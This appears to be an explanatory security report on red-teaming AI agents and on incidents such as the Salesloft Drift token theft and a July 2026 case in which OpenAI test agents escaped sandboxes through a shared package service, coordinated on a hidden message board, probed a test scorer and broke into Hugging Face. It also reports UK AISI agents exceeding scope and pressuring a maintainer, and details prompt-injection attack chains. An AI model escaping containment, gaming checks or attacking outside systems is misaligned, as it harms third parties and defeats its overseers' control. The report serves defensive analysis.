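Most of the public details of CAISI's test come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI gave the CAISI team early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system worked. The team red-teamed it after the release, so the flaws they found were in the version customers were already using. OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had been there.

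The UK's AI Security Institute had deeper access and a different task: testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the problems were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

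OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers wouldn't have had these advantages. It doesn't mention CAISI having comparable access beyond the early look at the system, so CAISI's attack may better show what a skilled outsider could have done.

### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, partly by using the agent itself. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures would block attempts to exploit them. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI.) The team later got past those measures by combining the flaws with *agent hijacking*, CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

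Under circumstances that OpenAI doesn't specify, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could access in that session, and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. This is worse than hijacking the agent alone, because an attacker who controls the agent's computer may be able to use its open sessions directly, without having to work through a model that may refuse the next request.

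OpenAI puts the success rate of the full chain at about 50% but doesn't give the number of attempts. That rate is high enough for an attacker who can try more than once. It can't be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's later competition, because those rates include participants' rough experiments, while CAISI was measuring a finished attack.

OpenAI could repair the product quickly partly because it hosts the agent's computer and didn't have to wait for customers to install an update. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the software flaws, made the hijacking harder or did both. Either fix could have stopped this attack, but removing the flaws is more lasting because nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection.

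More recent models are still more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests. When the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed, an average of 3.77% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who found a new flaw in the software around such an agent might therefore still be able to hijack the agent and exploit the flaw.

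Most of the evidence for CAISI's result comes from the company whose product it tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues in both companies' systems, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack, but outsiders cannot check the 50% figure or learn which circumstances the attack required.

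### Why separate tests could have missed the chain

Suppose OpenAI had hired one team to test the software and another to test the model, and the two had never spoken:

| Test | What the team might find | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Two flaws behind other security measures | An attacker can't exploit them |
| Model only | Planted text sometimes diverts the agent | An attacker can misuse the agent's tools |
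| Both together | The flaws become exploitable when someone hijacks the agent | An attacker can take over the agent's computer |

The first row is plausible, since CAISI's own specialists initially came to that conclusion. A vulnerability scanner would probably have reported nothing, because new flaws aren't in its database. The second team might have recorded the hijacking as a known weakness of language models. A simulated office like AgentDojo's would not have contained ChatGPT Agent's flaws, because its tools are invented.

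OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the hijacking contributed. But in MulVAL's terms, a tester who dismisses the two flaws wrongly rules out one condition of an attack step, and therefore every attack path that includes that step.

A software team could have avoided this error without running the model by following David C's advice to assume the worst about prompt injection. They would then have assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and might well have seen that the two flaws mattered. They still wouldn't have known whether the attack would work half the time or one time in a thousand.

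### Red-teaming that starts from identities

CAISI tested a product as its developer supplied it, whereas a company also has to test whatever it has connected to the product. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, describes how consultants at SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, approach this. Most of their clients have built an application around somebody else's language model. The application is usually a chatbot connected to internal documents, email, customer records or cloud services.

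The consultants therefore test the whole system. They want to know which identities the application uses, what those identities can read and do, and where an attacker could go next. Much of the work is the same as on any other network:

1. Take over an identity.
2. Find out what it can access.
3. Steal a token or an open session.
4. Use it to enter the next system, and continue until the target is within reach.

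Prompt injection is the main addition, and Van Tuyl compares it to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person. Because results vary, he recommends logging every input and output, repeating each attack and recording the conditions under which it worked. Repeating matters because a tester who tried CAISI's finished attack only once would have had an even chance of seeing it fail. The chance of five independent tries all failing would have been 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

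Van Tuyl is also sceptical of agents that work in a browser. Browsers hold tokens for sites where the user has already passed every login check, including any code sent to a phone, and attackers were stealing these tokens long before browsers had language models. The impersonation that CAISI made possible was similarly dangerous because the user had already logged in.

He says that his team mostly finds old mistakes in new systems, such as tokens with far more access than the application needs. He gives no figures, and SpecterOps sells software for mapping this kind of access. CAISI's attack only partly supports his claim. It used two conventional flaws, but CAISI needed the hijacking to make them useful.

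He advises companies to list the accounts their AI systems use, review what each can really do, and map the attack paths across every platform. Such a map wouldn't have revealed the two flaws CAISI found, but it could have shown a company how much an attacker would gain by exploiting them, which OpenAI and CAISI couldn't know for each customer.

### What PyRIT can and can't observe

Repeating attacks by hand is slow, so red-teamers often automate it. PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is a free tool from Microsoft that sends a set of attack prompts to a model, scores the replies and logs everything. It can also use a second model to adapt the prompts over several turns. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that PyRIT has no built-in way to represent an agent's state, authorisation or tool execution.

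Any role or permission in a PyRIT test therefore exists only in the text. In one kind of test, the tester tells the model that it has been given a more powerful role, asks it to do something that only that role allows, and scores whether it refuses. The score doesn't measure whether the company's database would have accepted the request.

A scorer that reads only the model's answer will raise a false alarm when the answer reports that some records were deleted but the model has no tool for deleting anything. It will also miss a successful attack when the model makes a forbidden tool call and then gives an innocent answer. Participants in Gray Swan's later competition had to make models do this.

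The Alliance estimates that PyRIT covers over 95% of core automated red-teaming, 80% of testing how an agent's model responds to attacks, and 40% of checking how the whole system behaves. It doesn't show how it calculated these percentages, so they are best treated as rough ratings. The Alliance's table of capabilities is more informative. It shows that PyRIT can test a model's responses about using a tool but can't observe the call itself, and that it can't examine how several agents work together because it tests one target at a time.

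Some of the Alliance's suggested tests sound more ambitious, such as raising an agent's permissions and then trying to open restricted databases. To run these, the tester would have to connect PyRIT to the agent's logs and tools, or to a simulation of them. PyRIT also doesn't cover network intrusion or bypassing a login. It could have helped CAISI try many versions of the hijacking, but it wouldn't have found the software flaws.

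PyRIT is still useful because it automates the logging and repetition that Van Tuyl recommends, and it can send thousands of prompts. But a company might mistake a good score for evidence about its agent's permissions.

### What six national agencies ask for before deployment

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published their guidance on adopting agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Using many of the agents in the earlier examples, such as an assistant with access to salaries, would go against this advice.

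The agencies address different parts of the guidance to different readers:

| Stage | Main readers | Some of the recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Red-team the agent, and test it in a sandbox before it goes into production |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Work out the threats to the system the agent will join, then increase its access in stages |
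| Operation | Vendors and operators | Carry out regular penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at the agent's behaviour |

An operator here is the organisation that runs the agent, such as the company in the salary example. The advice on red-teaming before production is mainly for the people who build and sell agents, though the agencies suggest operators refer to it when choosing a product. Operators have to consider their own systems when they model threats, and the agencies ask for red-team exercises once the agent is running.

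The guidance covers an agent inside a particular company only in general terms. The agencies ask for evaluations at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and resources, and recommend collecting several responses to the same prompt. They don't specify that a test copy should have the same accounts, connectors and inherited permissions as the real agent. A company could follow the advice to use a sandbox but connect the agent there to an empty test account, and the test wouldn't show what the agent could access with its maker's credentials.

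The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that existing evaluations only partly capture real deployments, and that the gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They propose analysing the whole system, including people, safeguards and hardware, with methods that safety engineers developed for other complex systems. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended regular red-teaming, and asked organisations to validate third-party tools and integrations before deployment. Validating integrations is closer to what a customer needs, since they often distinguish one company's agent from another's.

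All of this is advice. The agencies don't inspect anyone's agents, and a company that skips the tests breaks no rule in the guidance.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI itself tests AI systems under voluntary agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

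The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The evaluations can take place in classified facilities and may involve specialists from other parts of the government.

These evaluations mostly test whether a model could help somebody cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page of the renamed centre, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the centre concentrates on. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. This is sensible for that purpose, but a customer would learn little from it about whether an outsider could get a company's assistant, with its safeguards on,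 to email the payroll file.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "deployment". Developers use it to mean releasing a model to the public, while customers use it to mean connecting an agent to their company's mail, files and accounts, which may happen months later. A developer's "pre-deployment" evaluation therefore takes place before most customers have configured anything.

The test of ChatGPT Agent shows that the centre's work with developers can extend to a finished product, including the software around the model. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention any customer's configuration, and the announcement of the 2026 agreements doesn't mention testing customers' configurations. AI Agent Index notes that business customers can build their own connectors for ChatGPT through the MCP standard, so two companies with the same product may have agents that can reach very different systems.

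A newer federal scheme also focuses on models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published the text, so companies couldn't use it to judge what the tests covered. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the centre's staff as informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

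The centre comes closest to a customer's point of view in its agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government. According to NIST, the centre will support evaluations of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI programme. These evaluations happen later than a developer's release, but a government department could still give the agent new credentials and connectors after buying it.

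## The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens

An agent's supplier may hold credentials for its customers' systems, so a break-in at the supplier can expose many customers at once. This happened in August 2025 to companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for websites. Attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software and used them to copy data from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records about their own customers. The attackers were human and took the tokens from Drift's supplier, Salesloft, so they did not need to trick the chatbot.

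### Why Drift held tokens for other companies' systems

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it (Cloudflare, 2025). Drift could also connect to a company's Salesforce, Slack and Google email accounts. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator connected Drift to Salesforce by opening Drift's settings, signing in to Salesforce and authorising the link.

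Such links use *OAuth*, a standard that lets someone give one application access to another through tokens instead of a password. An *access token* gives the application access to the data, usually for a short time. A *refresh token* lets it get new access tokens without anyone signing in again, so a chatbot can keep working when no administrator is present. But an ordinary token works for whoever presents it. Salesforce doesn't require a password or a code from a phone as well, so a thief with a copy of Drift's token looks much like Drift.

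### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to reconstruct the break-in. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and took the customers' tokens.

Mandiant added in its final summary that the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets, and copied some secrets from the software's settings. One of these may have given them access to the AWS account, but Salesloft doesn't say so. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers entered GitHub or AWS, or why it kept customers' tokens in the cloud environment.

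*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers' main aim was to collect credentials. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

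Salesloft first said the theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one of its email accounts was exposed, which it would have missed if it had checked only its Salesforce link.

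Nobody has published a firm count of the victims. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The figure of 700 may include organisations whose data the attackers never got, and the figure of 22 leaves out any victims that did not disclose the breach. Cloudflare estimates that there were "hundreds" of victims.

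### Five days in Cloudflare's Salesforce account

Cloudflare published the most detailed report of any affected company. The attackers first signed in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days, they studied what the account contained and how the support team worked. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare didn't learn of the problem until 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens, and later reconstructed the theft from other logs.

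Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some do anyway. When it searched the stolen text, it found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Other security companies lost similar material. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Zscaler lost business contacts and the text of support cases, and that Palo Alto Networks warned that some of its case text might contain credentials.

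The theft therefore put companies at risk that may never have used Drift. A Cloudflare customer had only to paste a token into a support request. The full chain crosses several organisations:

| Link in the chain | Who controlled it | Could Drift's customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's AWS systems | Salesloft | No |
| Drift's AWS systems to the stored tokens | Salesloft | No |
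| Token to the customer's Salesforce records | The customer, which had authorised the connection | Yes |
| Salesforce records to credentials pasted into them | The customer and the people who wrote to it | Only by searching the text |
| Pasted credential to another system | The owner of that system | Only if the system was its own |

### What a customer's network model could have shown

A customer could have included Drift in its network model as an outside identity with access to Salesforce. It could have listed the records Drift's account could read, and watched when and from where the account signed in. But it couldn't have mapped the first two links, just as a company using another firm's Entra blueprint can't see who might add a credential at the publisher.

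A customer could have modeled the theft without knowing how Salesloft might fail. Ou and colleagues add hypothetical flaws to programs in MulVAL, and a customer can likewise assume that an attacker already holds a supplier's token. The model would then show everything the attacker could reach with it. At Cloudflare, the attackers also counted accounts, contacts and users, so the token apparently gave access to more than the support cases they stole. An administrator who saw this in advance might have asked why a chatbot for website visitors needed so much access.

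The model would probably still have missed the 104 tokens. A list of permissions shows that Drift may read support cases, but not that a customer once pasted a working credential into one. NetSPA had a similar gap with stolen passwords. Cloudflare found its tokens by searching the text for strings that looked like credentials. It could have run the same search before the theft and added an attack step to the model for each token.

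### Why testing the chatbot's answers would have missed it

If a red team had tested Drift on 7 August 2025, the day before the thefts began, and found that the chatbot refused every malicious request, that finding would have been accurate, but the attackers would still have got the data. They sent their requests straight to Salesforce, which answers requests that carry a valid token without involving the chatbot. Replacing Drift's language model with a safer one, or with a web form that used the same token, would have made no difference. Van Tuyl uses the incident to argue that the credential behind an AI system matters as much as the prompt.

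Testing a chatbot's answers is still worthwhile, because a visitor might persuade it to reveal something it shouldn't. But the test covers only what people can do through the chat window, which may be much less than the access token allows.

A red team could test much of the rest without involving the supplier. The company could authorise a test connection with the same permissions as the real one and give the testers its token. They would find out which records the token gives access to, whether it works from an unfamiliar network and whether anyone notices a large export. They would need Salesloft's consent to attack its GitHub account, and without it the first half of the chain would remain untested.

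Okta, which sells sign-in software, would have done well in such a test. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Other customers could have set up the same restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out that Drift had published its addresses before the attack, and that Salesforce lets administrators limit a connected application to listed addresses. Okta admits that the restrictions took significant effort and that many other online services don't offer them.

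The restriction adds a second condition to the attack step, since a thief needs both the token and a way to connect from an approved address. This stopped the attackers at Okta, but they had already been inside Drift's AWS systems, and requests sent from there might have passed the check. Okta also recommends using a cryptographic key to bind each token to the program that received it, so that a copy is useless on another machine. This would also fail if the attackers could steal the key or control the program.

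### Reaching an agent's cloud credentials through its input

In 2026, the security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker can also start with the input an agent processes. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found two flaws in a toolkit for agents on Amazon's AgentCore service. Malicious input could run commands inside the sandbox where an agent executes code. If the customer had attached an AWS role to that sandbox, the attacker could also obtain the role's temporary credentials. Amazon fixed the first flaw in April, Garcia got around the fix, and Amazon released a second fix in July. Both flaws have a CVSS severity score of 7.3 out of 10, but the harm to a company depends on its role's permissions. Unlike Drift's customers, the company could have seen the whole link from the sandbox to those permissions in its own cloud account,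 although it would have had to assume that the sandbox could leak credentials.

### What suppliers and customers changed

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and brought it back on 16 September. While Drift was offline, Salesloft replaced tokens and passwords, reduced privileges to the minimum each function needed, shortened sessions on its internal systems and improved its logging. It also stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub. According to 1mind (2026), Salesloft named 1mind's AI sales agents as Drift's successor in March 2026. Salesloft gives commercial reasons for gradually retiring Drift and doesn't mention the theft. Customers who switch will have a new supplier to include in their network models, and should check that Drift's old connections are gone.

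Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, then reconnected them with stricter controls and new secrets, which it now replaces every week. The attackers spent about four and a half days in its account before copying the support cases. If secrets had been replaced weekly, starting on a random day, there would have been about a 64% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of a replacement during that period. But the copying took only three minutes, and attackers who still had access to Drift's systems could have stolen the new secret too. Cloudflare also advises companies to monitor for large exports and unfamiliar locations, and never to give suppliers administrator accounts.

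Salesforce has made stolen refresh tokens less useful. Its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires partners to use *refresh token rotation*, in which each refresh token stops working once the application exchanges it for a new one. A stolen copy then works only until the real application next refreshes. If the thief refreshes first, the real application loses its connection, which gives the supplier a reason to investigate. Full Circle Insights, a Salesforce partner, dates the requirement to 11 May 2026 and says it covers applications that at least two customers use in production. Docusign (2026) also introduced approved address lists for refresh tokens and a limit that cancels any token left unused for 30 days.

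An earlier change by Salesforce dealt with a different kind of attack. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how attackers tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious application. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains that, from September 2025, most users can no longer open applications their company hasn't installed. This restriction probably wouldn't have protected Drift's customers, because they had connected Drift on purpose.

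Microsoft has concentrated on monitoring. SC Media reports that its Defender for Cloud Apps product now detects suspicious behaviour by connected applications in near real time and scores the risk of each application's permissions. Faster detection could shorten an intrusion like the one at Cloudflare, where the attackers were active for days, but it would help less against an attacker who already knew what to copy and needed only three minutes.

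Similar thefts followed. In autumn 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with links to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Okta, more than 200 organisations were exposed. In June 2026, attackers stole customers' tokens from Klue, which sells market intelligence. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that they got in with an old credential and used it to obtain the tokens. According to Huntress, a security company that lost sales data in the theft, Klue had created the credential for a prototype connection that it later abandoned, and had never disabled the credential. Suppliers were still introducing Salesforce's new token rules that summer, so the Klue theft is a poor test of whether those rules work. Klue could have found the forgotten credential by taking its own inventory, but the credential would not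 have appeared in its customers' network models.

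## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

AI agents can take credentials, as people did with Drift's tokens, and break into other companies without being told to. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did this during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes without direct internet access. They got out through an internal service that the sandboxes shared, then broke into Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models and datasets. The sandboxes were part of a company network, with accounts, shared services and routes that nobody had closed.

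### From a hacking test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI writes in its August technical report that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure everything the models could do. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's own network that fetched packages from public sites and kept copies.

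Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, and some use it to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
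| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers this, rebuilds the service, blocks the flaws it knows about and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
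| 19–20 July | An alert about its own network leads OpenAI to suspect its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. The counts are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to analyse it.

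According to its later timeline, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents. The agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first of those machines, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They also copied some private data, including a file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets or the company's published software. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

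OpenAI and METR give different explanations for why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the required proof for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

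### Four links between the sandbox and Hugging Face

The agents' route depended on four trust relationships. The table lists them in order, separates what each company had knowingly permitted from flaws nobody had found, and shows who could have included each link in a network model.

| Link | Known permission | Unknown flaw needed? | Who could have modelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential for Artifactory | Research sandboxes may fetch packages from it | Not to leave messages, but to gain administrator rights | OpenAI |
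| Artifactory's route to the internet | Artifactory may fetch packages from public sites | Yes | OpenAI, by supposing a flaw in Artifactory |
| Outside users' exposed credentials | Those users may upload data to Hugging Face | No | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| Processing of uploaded data | Hugging Face's machines open the datasets that users upload | Yes | Hugging Face, by supposing a flaw in the processing |

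This analysis is made in hindsight. The investigators' reports identify the route that worked, but an administrator in June would have had to notice it among many that led nowhere. The agents themselves tried various other attacks that failed.

### The shared credential

OpenAI could easily have put the first link in a network model, because it had created the credential itself and given it to many research sandboxes. Writing the right rule for what the credential allowed would have been harder. OpenAI meant it for fetching packages, but agents could also use it to leave each other notes without exploiting a software flaw. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had a copy. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

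Under Bishop's take-grant rules, two sandboxes that can write to the same service aren't isolated from each other. But a modeller might have labelled the account read-only and missed the connection. METR reports that the agents on the July message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. It adds that, as far as it understands, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

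OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July. But the sandboxes still shared the service, and by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there. If an administrator had deleted only the credential from an attack graph, the graph would have wrongly shown the sandboxes as isolated.

The credential also affected training, which no network model represents. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, training rewarded some of this behaviour, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July. Revoking a credential does not undo this learning.

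### The package service's route to the internet

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, as OpenAI said, but they could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. Both connections were deliberate. The only safeguard against an agent using the second connection was that Artifactory was supposed to do nothing but fetch packages.

OpenAI didn't know about the flaw that the agents used in July, so a scanner wouldn't have found it. But an administrator could have assumed a flaw in each program in turn, as Ou and colleagues do in MulVAL, and this would have shown a route from every sandbox to the internet. By late May, this assumption was no longer necessary, because agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory and an internal team had noticed some disallowed internet access. This information was available inside the company, but a model of the network would have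 helped only if somebody had added it.

In early July, OpenAI blocked the parts of Artifactory that it knew to be vulnerable but kept the route, and the agents soon reopened it through a different flaw. This repair resembles the weaker of the two in MulVAL's three-machine example. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment. It now requires two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk agents, so that a flaw in one layer shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. These restrictions slow research, since agents often need packages to do their work.

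OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access isn't enough when an agent can exploit a shared service with "transitive paths" to the outside. It also warns that unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and recommends that companies continually test their networks with their own red-team agents. Cohen and colleagues proposed simulation for a similar reason. Simulation has the advantage of not releasing a hacking agent on the network, whereas a company that follows OpenAI's advice has to contain its red-team agents better than OpenAI contained the agents in ExploitGym.

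### Credentials that users had left in public

The third link was outside OpenAI. OpenAI could not list every credential on the web that belonged to someone else, just as Drift's customers could not see how Salesloft stored the tokens. The most it could have done was assume that an agent with internet access would find some.

Hugging Face was in a better position to find the 14 credentials, because they were in a public dataset on its own site. It could have searched its public datasets for working credentials, as Cloudflare searched its support cases, and revoked any it found. One agent posted the 14 credentials to the message board, where other agents could use them. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services.

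The credentials made the attack easier, but a careful model of Hugging Face wouldn't have depended on them. The site is open to the public, so the model should start with an attacker who already has an ordinary account. METR reports that the agents tried to create accounts, although OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded.

### Hugging Face's processing of uploaded data

Hugging Face's production machines process datasets that users upload, so a stranger can choose a file for them to open. The agents uploaded malicious datasets that caused some of these machines to leak credentials and later to run commands. Hugging Face traced the intrusion to two flaws in the processing and has since fixed them.

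The two flaws were unknown, but the site routinely processed files. A network model could have included an arrow from every user to the processing machines, assuming that a malicious file would eventually take over one of them. David C recommends making the same assumption about prompt injection.

After that point, known permissions mattered more. The agents collected credentials for cloud services and groups of machines, and used them to move further into the network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. It recommends long-established measures such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. Hugging Face could have worked out in advance what each processing machine's identity could reach, without knowing about the flaws or AI agents.

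No single company could have modelled the whole route, because OpenAI's model would have ended at the internet and Hugging Face's would have started there. But each company could have found its own half by assuming one flaw at a time, and blocking either half would have stopped this attack.

### An attacker that starts inside

OpenAI's agents started inside the company, with access it had given them, and worked their way out, whereas models of network attacks usually start with an attacker on the internet. No outsider directed the agents or planted instructions for them. For Hugging Face, the attack looked more conventional, because the intruders came from outside.

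MulVAL can analyze attacks from inside the network if an administrator changes who is marked as malicious in its input. A company with AI agents could repeat the analysis with each agent as the attacker, starting from that agent's credentials and tools. It would have to include even agents that no outsider can contact.

It is safer to model the agents as a single attacker who holds everything that any of them has gained. Treating them as separate attackers would understate what they could reach together, because an agent that posted a credential to the message board in effect gave it to every agent that could read the board. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that aren't apparent when someone assesses each weakness separately.

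MulVAL's assumption that attackers never lose a privilege suits such agents, because later agents can use the access that earlier ones gained. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. They then created new public entry points to OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed a limited part of its research network. MulVAL would not have derived attack paths through these entry points before they existed.

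The agents' goal was also unusual. NetSPA ranks repairs by the values that an administrator gives to machines, and few administrators would have given a machine a high value because it held clues about how a test scorer worked. MulVAL's first phase suits such a case better because it lists everything an attacker could reach, whatever the attacker's goal.

### Why so many agents joined

Over 90% of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents. The incident, which involved real systems, is a large counterexample to Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them.

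Some of the messages worked much like prompt injection because they got agents to work for one another instead of for OpenAI. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

The agents ran under conditions very different from those of an ordinary company assistant. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, played a smaller part. OpenAI later found that the rate at which models attack systems outside the ExploitGym test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This figure is preliminary and comes from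 the company that makes the models. It also concerns only the agents' behaviour, and better instructions wouldn't have closed the route through Artifactory.

### A permitted route and a misconfigured one

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AISI also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The agents didn't have to break out to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters.

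In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

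A network model would have shown the route to the internet, because AISI had opened it on purpose, but the agents used it in ways they weren't meant to. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) notes that the agents' instructions identified the simulated networks they could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. These problems with the instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the information to solve the task as intended.

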